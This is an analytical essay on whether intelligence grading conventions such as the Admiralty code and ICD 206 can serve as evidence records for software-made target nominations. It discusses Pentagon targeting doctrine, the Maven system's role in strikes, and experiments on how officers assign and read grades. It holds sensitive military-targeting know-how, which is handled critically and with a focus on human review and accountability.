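# Intelligence source grading and citation standards as a model for evidence records on machine target nominations

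## What a machine target nomination is and why it needs an evidence record

A target nomination is a proposal that human reviewers consider a named object or person for attack. In a machine target nomination, software has produced or ranked the proposal by combining data of varying quality from several sources, such as satellite images, intercepted radio traffic, informants' reports and old database entries. Intelligence services faced the same difficulty long before targeting software existed, and they developed conventions for handling it. They grade the reliability of each source and the credibility of what it reports, cite sources in a set form, and keep evidence separate from judgement. It is an open question whether these conventions can be preserved for each piece of evidence after software has merged many pieces into one nomination. This matters in practice because people decide on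 attacks using the merged result.

### How a target gets onto a list

The US armed forces describe their targeting procedure in *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), which defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander may act against. It can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. The definition depends on function, and *Joint Publication 3-60* acknowledges that functional characteristics are often hard to discern. A camera can record the shape of a building and the trucks parked outside it, but the building's use as a command post is an inference.

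Reading current joint publications now requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* chart (March 2025), so outsiders have to work from the 2018 edition. The main steps do not seem to have changed, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers nomination, vetting, validation and prioritisation.

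Analysts start by asking which of the adversary's systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, matter to the commander's objectives. They then divide each system into components until they reach single entities. An entity that looks like a potential target becomes a "target development nomination". Analysts open an electronic target folder for it under the entity's own identifier. The folder is a set of web pages and linked data containing intelligence, operational, planning and legal information. Analysts develop the entity in basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each with a minimum set of data. Once it meets the intermediate standard and passes the command's quality control, it goes on the candidate target list.

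The next step, vetting, is optional. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to re-examine a candidate target that has a high risk of being mischaracterised or that may serve civilians as well as the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional because reviewing every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases. The agencies' answer clarifies how much risk and uncertainty the target carries, but it does not bind the commander, who may still strike.

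A board then normally validates the target, checking that it fits the commander's objectives and criteria and that engaging it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Commands then nominate validated targets for a set period, and the joint force commander approves a merged and ranked list. Doctrine therefore uses "nominate" both for this step and for the earlier one, when an entity enters the process. The evidence matters most at the earlier nomination, because any error made there carries into the later steps.

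A separate no-strike list names objects protected by international law or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals and schools. Staff update the list continuously, but it can stop a nomination only if someone has entered the protected object on it.

This is the deliberate version of the procedure. For targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, staff use a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and do the development work in less time.

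### Where software enters

The automation that the Joint Chiefs of Staff described in 2018 was largely clerical. Programs searched databases for possible targets, compiled folders on request, helped match weapons to targets and passed approved lists to command systems. No single tool covered the whole process. The Joint Chiefs called all this decision support. They warned that if weather data passes from machine to machine until it reaches a user who does not know its strengths and weaknesses, or whether a weather specialist has reviewed it, that user may make a risky decision based on inaccurate or outdated information. Machine target nominations pose nearly the same problem, with an informant's report in place of the weather data.

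The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, goes further than those clerical tools. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it can combine separate systems, data streams and intelligence for commanders and greatly speed up targeting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a critical opinion article, lists its inputs as satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports. Hudson also cites *Washington Post* reporting that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested coordinates and ranked targets in the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Reuters later reported that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from the system. A program that ranks targets does part of the nominating, regardless of who signs the form.

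Maven has spread quickly. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, Harper reports. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard is now pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten"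 older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

According to Harper, the same AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. That is about 340 a day, though this is the rate of strikes, not reviews. Many of the targets were probably in a database before the campaign began, since combatant commands maintain target databases for contingency plans. Even so, a staff working at that rate will not send many candidates to an optional vetting step.

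In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which he said would bring "stable funding and resourcing", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The deadline was the end of the fiscal year in September. The memo also promises rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for the system's performance, Bloomberg (2026) reports. Such testing can establish how often a system is right across many cases, but a reviewer assessing one nominated building also needs to know what evidence the system had for that nomination.

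### Many reports behind one symbol

An evidence item is one report, detection, intercept or database entry that bears on a nomination. Fusion combines several evidence items into one estimate. Programmers can build it as a rule (nominate when two sources agree), as a probability calculation where each item raises or lowers the odds, or as a model trained on past cases to weigh its inputs. The evidence record is the file attached to one nomination. It lists the evidence items with their grades, citations and dates, and describes how the software combined them.

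The evidence record could sit inside the electronic target folder, but it covers only the reasons for believing that the target is what the nomination describes. When staff prepare to assign forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want each target file to hold four kinds of information: target development data, an analysis of the weapons required, an estimate of collateral damage, and calculations of likely losses on the way to the target. The last three depend on the nomination's description being correct.

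Reviewers may be looking at a map. A Palantir image of Maven in heise online's *Palantir*, an article on the Feinberg memo, shows a satellite view of a Chinese base on Woody Island in the South China Sea, overlaid with range rings, unit symbols and targets. A symbol on a map can look the same whether it is based on four sound reports or on one bad report that four offices have passed along. A single score has the same defect. Two nominations can have identical scores even if one is based on a trusted informant and a recent image and the other on several weak hints. A reviewer can tell them apart only by examining the underlying evidence, so the software must keep that evidence.

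Hudson argues that human review means little when reviewers see only the recommendation, cannot examine the data behind it and must decide within seconds. The article gives no figures on how often reviewers work under those conditions. It does distinguish lack of access to the data from lack of time, and these problems need different remedies. A good evidence record lets reviewers trace the data behind a recommendation, but it doesn't give them more time to decide, and a long record may well add to the time pressure.

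*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case that shows how much can depend on one evidence item. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's image detection picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection of a vehicle is evidence that a vehicle is there, but claims about who is in it and what they intend each need their own evidence.

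An evidence record would slow commanders down somewhat, and they may object to it. But existing doctrine already asks for part of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the unit that plans the mission to receive the analytical reasoning behind a nomination along with the target, because planners do better work when they know why they have the task. An evidence record would add the sources to that reasoning.

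### Three conventions written for readers

The Admiralty code, a NATO convention, gives each report a letter from A to F for source reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for information credibility. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), the US rule on sourcing, requires a numbered endnote for each source that a specific part of an analysis depends on. It also calls for source descriptors, which briefly explain what makes a source strong or weak, and a summary statement that assesses all the sources together.

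Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for US intelligence analysis. It requires analysts to distinguish evidence from their own assumptions and judgements. It also separates the likelihood that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement.

All three were written for a person reading a written report. Someone who sees "B2" at the top of a page knows that the grade applies to that page and can read the rest accordingly. A fusion program may extract coordinates and the words "command post" from the same page without the B2.

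### The Building 14 example

In a hypothetical case, software fuses five evidence items and nominates Building 14 as a military command post. A sixth item exists, but the software does not use it.

| Item | Content | Fused? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A human source's report that the building is a military command post, graded B2 | Yes |
| R2 | A partner service's report saying the same | Yes |
| R3 | An intercept placing a military radio nearby | Yes |
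| R4 | An image classifier's detection of military vehicles, with a score of 0.91 | Yes |
| R5 | A facility database entry reading "military", last checked seven years ago | Yes |
| R6 | A public listing of a clinic at the address | No |

The table shows that the five items vary in how well they support the claim that the building is a command post, even though they agree and appear as one symbol on the map. Only R1 and R2 bear directly on the claim, and R2 may come from the same informant as R1. R3 places a radio near the building, not necessarily inside it. R4 is about vehicles. Its 0.91 is the output of an image classifier, while R1's B2 is a person's assessment of a source and a report, so the two have no common scale, although a fusion program has to treat them as if they did. R5 supports "military" but not "command post", and nobody has confirmed even that for seven years. According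 to Hudson, stale information of this kind apparently also contributed to the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

R6 is the only item that would lead a careful officer to ask for vetting, which doctrine reserves for targets that might be mischaracterised or have a civilian use. Nothing in R1 to R5 suggests either possibility. R6 does not prove the nomination wrong, because the clinic may have closed or may share the building with a headquarters. If nobody has entered the clinic on the no-strike list, checking the list will not catch it, and the validation board, whose members have legal duties to verify what they approve, will receive a file in which every item supports the nomination.

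## Grading one report with the Admiralty code

The software fused five items to nominate Building 14, but only R1 has a grade, B2. The letter reflects the source's record, competence and authenticity, and the number reflects how believable the report is given everything else on file. The table gives the label and meaning of each level, condensed from *STANAG 2511*, the January 2003 NATO agreement on intelligence reports.

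| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, though some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally in the past, and deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used in the past, and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past, and unworthy of any confidence |
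| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | May not be independent, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a 2, but no conflict with the target's earlier behaviour |
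| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's reported or established behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Flatly contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | New information with nothing to compare it with |

The "target" in these definitions is whatever the service is collecting intelligence on. Nobody need be planning to attack it.

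### How an officer reaches a grade

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016), known as AJP-2, places grading before a report is analysed or combined with other material. Staff first log the report and file it with others on the same matter, and an evaluator then grades it.

The evaluator assigns the letter by checking what the source has reported before and how much of it proved correct. If the source is a sensor, the evaluator uses the equipment's known accuracy instead. The evaluator assigns the number by comparing the report with other information on the same subject, without considering the source. Both steps involve personal judgement, as the doctrine states.

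NATO wants the two steps kept apart because a normally impeccable source is sometimes wrong, and because one true report does not make its source completely reliable. If evaluators let the letter influence the number, a trusted informant's worst report would look credible on reputation alone. When the steps are separate, evaluators can grade one report from a B source B2 and the next B6, if the service has no other information on the second report's subject.

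Under the doctrine, analysts should consider a source's access when assigning both the letter and the number. A technician, for example, can describe a weapon's capability better than a passer-by outside the factory.

NATO does not always require the two characters for strategic and operational intelligence, as long as analysts still do the same reasoning in their heads. That may be enough for a colleague who can phone the analyst. But an item that someone evaluated carefully may reach a fusion program without a grade, and the program can't use reasoning that nobody wrote down.

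### From the Admiralty to AJP-2.1

The Admiralty was the ministry that ran the British navy. According to the blog article *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, the code dates from 1939, when the Director of Naval Intelligence needed a short way to rate a large volume of reports from ships, agents and allied services without attaching a long caveat to each.

NATO later wrote the code into its standardisation agreements (STANAGs), which commit members to a common practice. The definitions in the table come from STANAG 2511, though much of the academic literature refers to an earlier agreement, STANAG 2022. The procedure is now in AJP-2.1, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016). A standards catalogue marks that edition inactive and lists two restricted successors, from November 2021 and May 2022. The May 2022 edition is probably in force, although another catalogue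 still shows NATO's 2016 agreement on AJP-2.1 as current. AJP-2 also became restricted with its July 2020 edition. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the older texts and cannot check whether the definitions have changed since.

NATO was already changing the wording in 2016. AJP-2 kept "Confirmed by other sources" as the label for level 1, but a ratification draft of AJP-2.1 replaced it with "Completely credible". The draft also graded the reliability of a "collection capability" instead of a "source". The new terms suit sensors better, but readers could check the old level 1 label by finding out whether a second source existed, and they have no such check for "completely credible".

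The US Army has its own version, in an appendix to its field manual FM 2-22.3, *Human Intelligence Collector Operations*. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the definitions of the letters, which rest on authenticity, trustworthiness and competency as well as on past reporting. Under these definitions, an officer who suspects that a hostile service has taken control of an informant with an excellent record has grounds to lower the informant's letter at once. The officer would have little basis for doing so under STANAG 2511, which emphasizes past performance.

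The numbers differ too, most awkwardly at level 4. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives credibility definitions in the Army's style, in which a 4 means that the report is unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject. Under STANAG 2511, a report with no other information to compare it with gets a 6, and a 4 means that the report conflicts with what the service already knows. Two allied officers can follow their own manuals correctly and give the same report different numbers. A record that contains a partner's 4 needs to include the name of the manual the partner used.

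British police forces use a shorter scale called 3x5x2, which has three grades for the source: reliable, untested and not reliable. Five information grades mostly describe how the source came to know the information, with separate grades for direct knowledge, corroborated indirect knowledge and uncorroborated indirect knowledge. Two codes govern sharing. The police scale has fewer reliability grades than NATO's, but it puts untested sources in the middle instead of at the bottom. It also separates direct knowledge from hearsay, whereas R1's B2 grade does not show whether the informant has ever been inside Building 14.

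### Grades for R1, R2 and R3

The number an officer assigns depends on what is already on file, so the order of arrival matters. In this example, the database entry R5 arrived first, followed by R3, R1, R2 and finally the vehicle detection R4.

R3, the intercept, is a sensor report, so its letter depends on the receiver and the method of locating transmitters. The equipment has a good record, but short transmissions among buildings leave some doubt, so the letter is B. For the number, the officer can compare the intercept only with R5, a seven-year-old entry reading "military". The two are consistent, but an entry that old does not make the intercept probable, so the number is 3. The grade B3 applies to the claim that a military radio transmitted near Building 14. A program that copies it onto the claim "Building 14 is a command post" applies it to a claim nobody graded.

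The informant behind R1 has reported before and has usually been right, which rules out D, E and F. The officer grades the source B rather than A because he or she still doubts how the informant knows what goes on inside the building, and an A requires a source the officer can depend on with confidence. No earlier item describes the building as a command post, so the officer cannot call the report confirmed. But R5 and R3 both fit the report, and the officer thinks they make it likely, so it gets a 2. A stricter colleague might consider an old database entry and a nearby radio too little evidence and write 3, and the definitions would not settle which of them was right.

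R2 comes from a partner service that does not name its source. The partner has a good record and would earn a B, but it only passed the claim on. The officer knows nothing about the person who made the claim, so the letter is F. R2 agrees with R1, but a 1, for "confirmed", requires certainty that the two reports have different sources, and R2 may come from R1's own informant. With R1 set aside, R2 has the same support that R1 had, from R5 and R3. It also makes the same claim, so it should get the same number, which makes its grade F2. Grading the partner and counting R1 as confirmation would have wrongly given R2 a B1, one of the best grades on the scale.

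### Faults in the scale

The simplest fault in the code is the position of F, the letter given to R2. F means that the officer does not know how reliable the source is, yet it comes after E, which is for a source that has proved worthless. The number 6 has the same problem in coming after 5. A programmer who treats the letters as a ranking and sets the software to accept only "D or better" will exclude R2 but admit a report from a source that is usually wrong. The wording of *STANAG 2511* encourages this reading, since it reserves 6 for cases where no "higher rating" is accurate.

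The numbers from 1 to 5 also combine two different measures, corroboration ("confirmed by other sources") and probability ("probably true"). A report can be corroborated but false, as when two honest observers have seen the same decoy, or uncorroborated but close to certain. Read literally, the definition of level 1 requires only that the new report and the existing information on the subject come from different sources, not that they agree. An independent report that contradicted everything on file would therefore meet the definitions of both 1 and 5. No sensible officer would grade it 1, but a programmer turning the definitions into rules would have to add the requirement that the new report agree with the existing information.

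Levels 4 and 5 depend on conflict with what the service already believes, so a report's grade can depend on when it arrives. An officer who receives R6, the public listing of a clinic at the address, after R1 to R5 can reasonably grade it 4, because it tends to conflict with a settled picture of a military building. If R6 had arrived first, the same officer could have given the 4 to R1 instead. This is a serious weakness in a targeting file, where the late report may be the one that ought to stop the attack. The first true report that a headquarters had moved into a former clinic would also look doubtful.

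No one has to revise a number when the file changes, either. R3 received its 3 when only R5 was available. After R1 and R4 arrived, an officer grading R3 afresh might well write 2. But R3 was part of the reason for R1's 2, so careless revision would let the two reports raise each other's grades without any new evidence. A program that fused R3 as a separate item and also gave R1 extra weight for its 2 would count the intercept twice.

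The letter has a different limitation, since it has to cover everything the source talks about. R1's informant may be excellent on convoys, which pass the informant's window every day, but have no idea what happens inside Building 14. NATO advises evaluators to adjust for access, but the B does not show whether anyone did. The Army's wider definition makes this harder to see, because an honest but incompetent source and a competent liar could both get a D.

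Some critics also reject the rule that officers must rate the source and the report independently. *Quantitative Information Evaluation*, a chapter on modelling the process, lists this rule among the doctrine's shortcomings, along with its neglect of relations between sources that report the same information. In experiments, officers tend to link the two ratings anyway. The critics have a point, because when the service knows nothing else about a subject, the source's record is the best guide to whether the report is true. The doctrine makes more sense as a rule about procedure. An officer can judge the source and the report separately, and record both results, without assuming that the source's reliability has no bearing on the report's truth.

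### Repairs and the case for two characters

The difference between R1's B2 and R2's F2 is informative, even if the definitions fit together loosely. Capet and Revault d'Allonnes therefore seem to go too far in *Information Evaluation in the Military Domain*. They argue, on purely conceptual grounds, that such faults could make information evaluation impossible, which would affect everything that depends on it. Their warning matters more for software, which applies a bad definition as written, whereas an experienced officer would quietly correct it.

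Two of the proposed repairs address F and 6. Icard regroups the scale so that F falls between C and D, and 6 between 3 and 4, because people in experiments gave these grades middling probabilities. This stops an unknown source from ranking below a discredited one, but it also gives complete ignorance the same place as evenly balanced evidence. *Formalising Information Scoring in a Multivalued Logic Framework* uses a logic with more values than true and false to distinguish an indifferent level of trust from the impossibility of measuring trust. This approach is better for target nominations because a reviewer who knows that nobody could assess a source can ask for more collection, while one who sees a middling grade may assume that somebody has already weighed the evidence.

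*An Extension of STANAG2022 for Information Scoring* separates a source's trustworthiness from its proficiency, which the Admiralty code combines in one reliability letter. It also adds the likelihood of the information and calculates one score from all three. In the Building 14 example, the separate entries would show that the informant is honest but poorly placed to know about the building's interior. The single score would hide that distinction, so a record using this method would need to keep the entries as well.

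In *Information evaluation in fusion using information correlation*, Besombes, Nimier and Cholvy address the numbers. They define evaluation by the correlation between two pieces of information, which they estimate with an ontology, a formal map of concepts and the relations between them. If the ontology recorded that command posts usually have radios, R3 would support R1 to some degree. A computer can repeat the calculation whenever a new item arrives, which would help update outdated numbers. However, correlated content doesn't show that reports have independent sources. R1 and R2 would correlate almost perfectly, as expected if both came from the same informant.

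In Icard's own proposal, the officer first grades the message's credibility and then adjusts that number for the source's reliability letter, which is how officers seem to think in practice. To grade credibility, the officer ranks the possible situations that fit some piece of available evidence from most to least plausible. A message that holds in the most plausible situations gets a 1, and messages that hold only further down the ranking get 2 to 5. If none of the available evidence is usable, the message gets a 6. In Icard's notation, C²m means that the officer gives message m a credibility of 2, and [Rᴮm]C²m means that m has a credibility of 2 after an update for a B source. Because the process ends in one adjusted number, an auditor would need the original number and letter to undo the adjustment if R1's informant later turned out to be a fabricator.

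*Facts versus Interpretations in Intelligence* proposes a related taxonomy of nine message types, based on whether the content is true, false or indeterminate and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. A true message from an honest source ranks highest, and a false one from a dishonest source ranks lowest. An honest mistake ranks above a true statement from someone who meant to deceive. The taxonomy is meant to help officers separate facts from their own interpretations, as STANAG 2511 requires. But an officer grading R1 doesn't know whether Building 14 is a command post or whether the informant is lying, and wouldn't need a grade if they did. The taxonomy looks more useful after an attack, when investigators can establish what was true and work back to the reports.

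The old code has advantages over these schemes. As the blog article on its history points out, the whole evaluation fits in two characters, which an officer can assign without a computer. Icard also says the scale rates relevant dimensions and has enough levels to make useful distinctions. According to NATO, grades built up over time indicate what different sources can do and help staff choose among them. That benefit depends on many people using the same scale for years, so a better scale that only a few specialists understood would not provide it.

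For *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2017), Kantor, Egan and colleagues interviewed specialists who exchange warnings about computer attacks. They found no established practice for encoding confidence, and nearly everyone they consulted thought a standard scheme would greatly improve sharing. One state-level expert had a homemade scale on which "high" meant confirmation by analysis or by several sources, and "low" meant suspicious activity. Much like the Admiralty code, this scale mixes corroboration with other kinds of evidence. Another expert warned that confidence ratings give a "false sense of precision" when they rest on a single analyst's opinion.

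A small fix would be to keep the two-character grade and store its context with it. The evidence record for R2 could read: "F2 under STANAG 2511, for the claim that Building 14 is a military command post; original source unknown, received through a partner service; compared with R3 and R5 on the date of grading; R1 set aside because it may share the same source." An officer could write this in about a minute. It would not correct the definitions, but a later reader could see that the F means "unknown", that the 2 predates R4, and that nobody had compared the report with the clinic listing.

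## How consistently people assign and read the grades

The officer in the Building 14 example judged each source and each report separately, and compared every report with the rest of the file. Experiments going back to the 1960s suggest that working officers often don't judge the letter and the number independently, and that readers can interpret the same grade quite differently. Both problems matter for fusion, because a programmer has to convert R1's B2 into a quantity before the software can calculate with it.

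### How graders use the scale

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the ratings that US Army staff gave to short field reports during an exercise with the Tactical Operations System, an early computer system for battlefield information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises their results. Many reports had no rating. When staff did rate a report, they usually chose the same position on the reliability and accuracy scales. A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6 made up 87% of the ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%.

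B2 may have been so common because the exercise supplied mostly good sources and believable reports. The share of A1 is harder to explain that way. If the two characters were unrelated, the share of Bs multiplied by the share of 2s would equal B2's share of the ratings, which was 74%. A1 could then make up at most 14% of 14%, or about 2% of the ratings, which would happen if the shares of Bs and 2s were both 86%. A1 made up 6%, so the two characters were related. Some of that link is legitimate, because good sources should produce more credible reports, so it doesn't prove that graders broke the rule about judging the two separately.

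In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared ratings by officers on an intelligence course with the school's model answers. The officers chose a different letter about one time in seven and a different number about half the time. A flow chart of simple questions leading to a rating did not improve the results. The model answers are the instructors' opinion, so the test measured agreement with the instructors rather than accuracy. Still, differing half the time is a poor result for the number, which is supposed to be based on a comparison with other information.

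Graders may use a source's reliability as a cue to the credibility of its information, but not the other way round. This finding comes from another Army study, *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978), as summarised in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). When they do, the source's record counts twice in the grade. R1's officer wrote 2 because R3 and R5 fitted the report. An officer who wrote 2 simply because the informant is usually right would have produced the same B2, and only a note of the items compared would show the difference.

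Anyone who uses a language model to assign the grades could run the same checks on it. A tester would give the model the same report twice to see whether the grade stays the same, then change only the description of the source to see whether the credibility number changes. Agreement with past human grades would be a weak test, because on ratings like those from the 1968 exercise, a model could score 74% by answering B2 every time.

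### What probability readers attach to a grade

Samet's own experiment mainly tested how people read the grades. The participants were 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course. Sixteen had never used the scales before the course, and the others had between six months and four years of experience. They completed pencil-and-paper tasks in two sessions two weeks apart. Even this late in their training, they could fill in only 64% of the words missing from the definitions of the grades.

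In one task, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the chance of the attack. They did this for each letter alone, for each number alone, and for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers for the single letters and numbers.

| Letter alone | Average probability | Number alone | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
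| A | 86% | 1 | 93% |
| B | 73% | 2 | 79% |
| C | 57% | 3 | 61% |
| D | 36% | 4 | 38% |
| E | 18% | 5 | 21% |

The captains disagreed widely about each level, even though their average answers fall in fairly even steps that a programmer might be tempted to copy into a lookup table. Their answers ran from 53% to 90% for a 2, "probably true", and from 40% to 80% for both a C and a 3. Disagreement generally grew towards the bottom of the scales. When a grade had both characters, the gap between the highest and lowest answer averaged a little under half of the whole scale, though it was narrow for A1.

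The true disagreement was probably larger than the results show, because Samet excluded 12 of the 49 intelligence officers who attended both sessions after some of their answers proved incoherent. Excluding them was reasonable for studying how the scale works for people who use it sensibly, but officers like them would also read grades in the field.

The captains agreed much more on order than on amounts. When Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations, the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Meeland and Rhyne had found similar agreement in 1967 when they asked people who collect, analyse and use intelligence how much confidence they would place in differently graded reports. There is therefore some evidence to support using the grades to sort reports in a program, but multiplying or adding the grades would require closer agreement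 on amounts than these readers showed.

Even the spacing between levels depends on the question raters are asked. Meeland and Rhyne found a nearly constant ratio of confidence between neighbouring numbers, so the ratio for a B1 to a B2 was roughly the same as for a B3 to a B4. The captains' probabilities fell by nearly constant amounts. The two results are compatible because relative confidence and probability are different quantities, but a programmer who uses the spacing of one for the other will get the lower grades wrong.

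Samet describes individual captains as relatively consistent in their own numerical readings. Kelly and colleagues take a less favourable view of the same experiment, in which captains chose the likelier of two differently graded reports and later gave each grade a probability. They point out that in about a third of cases, a captain's probabilities either contradicted the earlier choice or were equal and so did not support it. The two accounts are compatible if the captains kept roughly to their own scales but were inconsistent when two reports seemed about equally likely.

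R2's grade, F2, has no value in the table because Samet left F and 6 out of the probability tasks, reasoning that nobody could assign a number to them. F did appear in another task, where the captains estimated the missing character of a grade after a computer fault had supposedly deleted it. Ten captains gave every possible character the same chance. The other 27, on average, thought a 5 more than twice as likely as a 1 for an F source (21% against 9%, after scaling the answers to add up to 100%), which suggests that many readers treat "unknown" as a bad sign.

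The same data put an F source at about 50%, if we set aside the share that these 27 captains gave to a 6 and weight the other numbers by the average probabilities in the table. That falls between C at 57% and D at 36%, which is where Icard would move the F. But the figure is an average of guesses about a missing character, so a program has little reason to enter 50% for R2's unknown source.

The deleted-character task also tested whether the captains treated the two scales as independent, as the Army manual required. Ten did, judging every character equally likely. The other 27 expected the two grades to match, so they thought a report from a C source would most likely carry a 3. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

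### Which character counts for more

The captains relied mostly on the number. Samet gave them 100 pairs of reports, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain relied mostly on the letter in both sessions.

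The probabilities also show that readers relied more on the number than on the letter. A drop of one number lowered the probability readers assigned to a report by about 15 percentage points on average, while a drop of one letter lowered it by about 7. Readers gave a 2 on its own 79%, and adding a B raised that only to 81%. This is a problem because the number is also the part of the grade that graders assigned least consistently. Baker and Mace's officers departed from the model answer on it half the time.

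Later evidence makes it less certain that people give the number more weight than the letter. Kelly and colleagues tested 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from the UK, of whom 62% already knew the scales. Each analyst saw six grades without a report and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Across these ratings, the letter and the number had almost equal influence.

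The clearest comparisons are between a grade with the better letter and a grade with the better number. On accuracy, the analysts rated E1 somewhat above A5, but their ratings did not differ significantly between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The captains in 1975 had separated A5 and E1 far more widely, giving A5 38% and E1 roughly twice that. On trustworthiness, the analysts favored the better letter in all three comparisons, even though they were asked about the information and not its source. A second experiment, with 175 members of the public, gave broadly similar results, except that E1 lost its advantage on accuracy.

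An earlier study by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) also found no unequal weighting when analysts judged accuracy. Kelly and colleagues suggest that context may explain the contrast with Samet, who gave the captains a concrete message about an attack, while Kelly's analysts saw only the codes. The labels may also have mattered. The captains read 1 as "confirmed by other sources", while the analysts read the newer "completely credible", which a poor reliability letter may more easily outweigh. Nobody has separated these explanations, and training also changed over the fifty years between the two groups.

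The wording of the question on the screen of someone reviewing a target nomination could therefore matter. Reviewers asked whether they trust R1 will probably think more about the informant than reviewers asked whether R1 is accurate. In both 2025 experiments, accuracy ratings were also the most dependable predictor of whether people would use the information, so it is probably better to ask about accuracy.

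Mandel and colleagues also worried that readers become inconsistent when the letter and the number disagree. In two small experiments, they asked a total of 57 analysts to judge the same grades twice. Their answers seemed more consistent for matched grades such as A1 and E5 than for mismatched ones such as A5 and E1. That would have been mildly reassuring about B2, which is a matched grade.

Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the original four researchers, traced at least part of this result to the scoring. The original formula produced smaller errors when answers were near the ends of the scale, where answers to A1 and E5 tend to fall. With a new formula, the partly mismatched grades, such as A3 and C1, had the smallest errors in both new experiments and in the old data. In the old data, the average error was 0.20 for these grades, 0.23 for the most mismatched grades and 0.30 for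 the matched ones.

This reversal is also somewhat suspect, because the new formula mildly penalises answers near the ends. A fairer comparison uses only grades whose answers tend to fall near the middle. Among these, the matched grade C3 had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. A designer has no good basis for assuming that people read matched grades more consistently, or for flagging mismatched grades as noisy.

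### Giving B2 a fixed value

If the programmer of the fusion software enters 81%, the captains' average, for every B2, the software will treat any two B2 reports alike, whatever the day or the reviewer. That is an advantage over leaving readers to interpret the grade, because the 37 captains could not do so consistently.

The error in assigning the grade remains, however. R1 could also defensibly have been given a 3, and the captains' average for B3 was 67%. If the software accepted only reports above 75%, the choice of number would decide whether R1 counted. Judging by Baker and Mace's officers, people would often disagree about which number to assign.

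A programmer could make things worse by storing separate values for the letter and the number and treating them as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, 73% for B and 79% for 2 would combine to 91%. The captains said 81% when they saw the letter and number together. The extra ten points come from counting the overlap between the two twice.

The 81% also rests on little evidence. It comes from 37 American captains on one course in the 1970s, who were asked about an attack on a camp, not the function of a building. The modern experiments don't replace it, because the largest, by Kelly and colleagues, showed participants no grade containing a B or a 2 and so didn't test the most common grade in the 1968 exercise. That exercise is also old, and most of its ratings came from staff using a computer system the Army was still developing.

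More important, 81% is what the captains thought a B2 meant, not the share of B2 reports that proved true. A service could find that share only by following up its graded reports and counting. Samet wanted to replace the two characters with a single probability, which officers would learn to assign so that about 70% of the reports they rated at 70% turned out to be true. The paper warns that this would be hard to achieve. Twenty-one of the 37 captains favoured a single scale of some kind.

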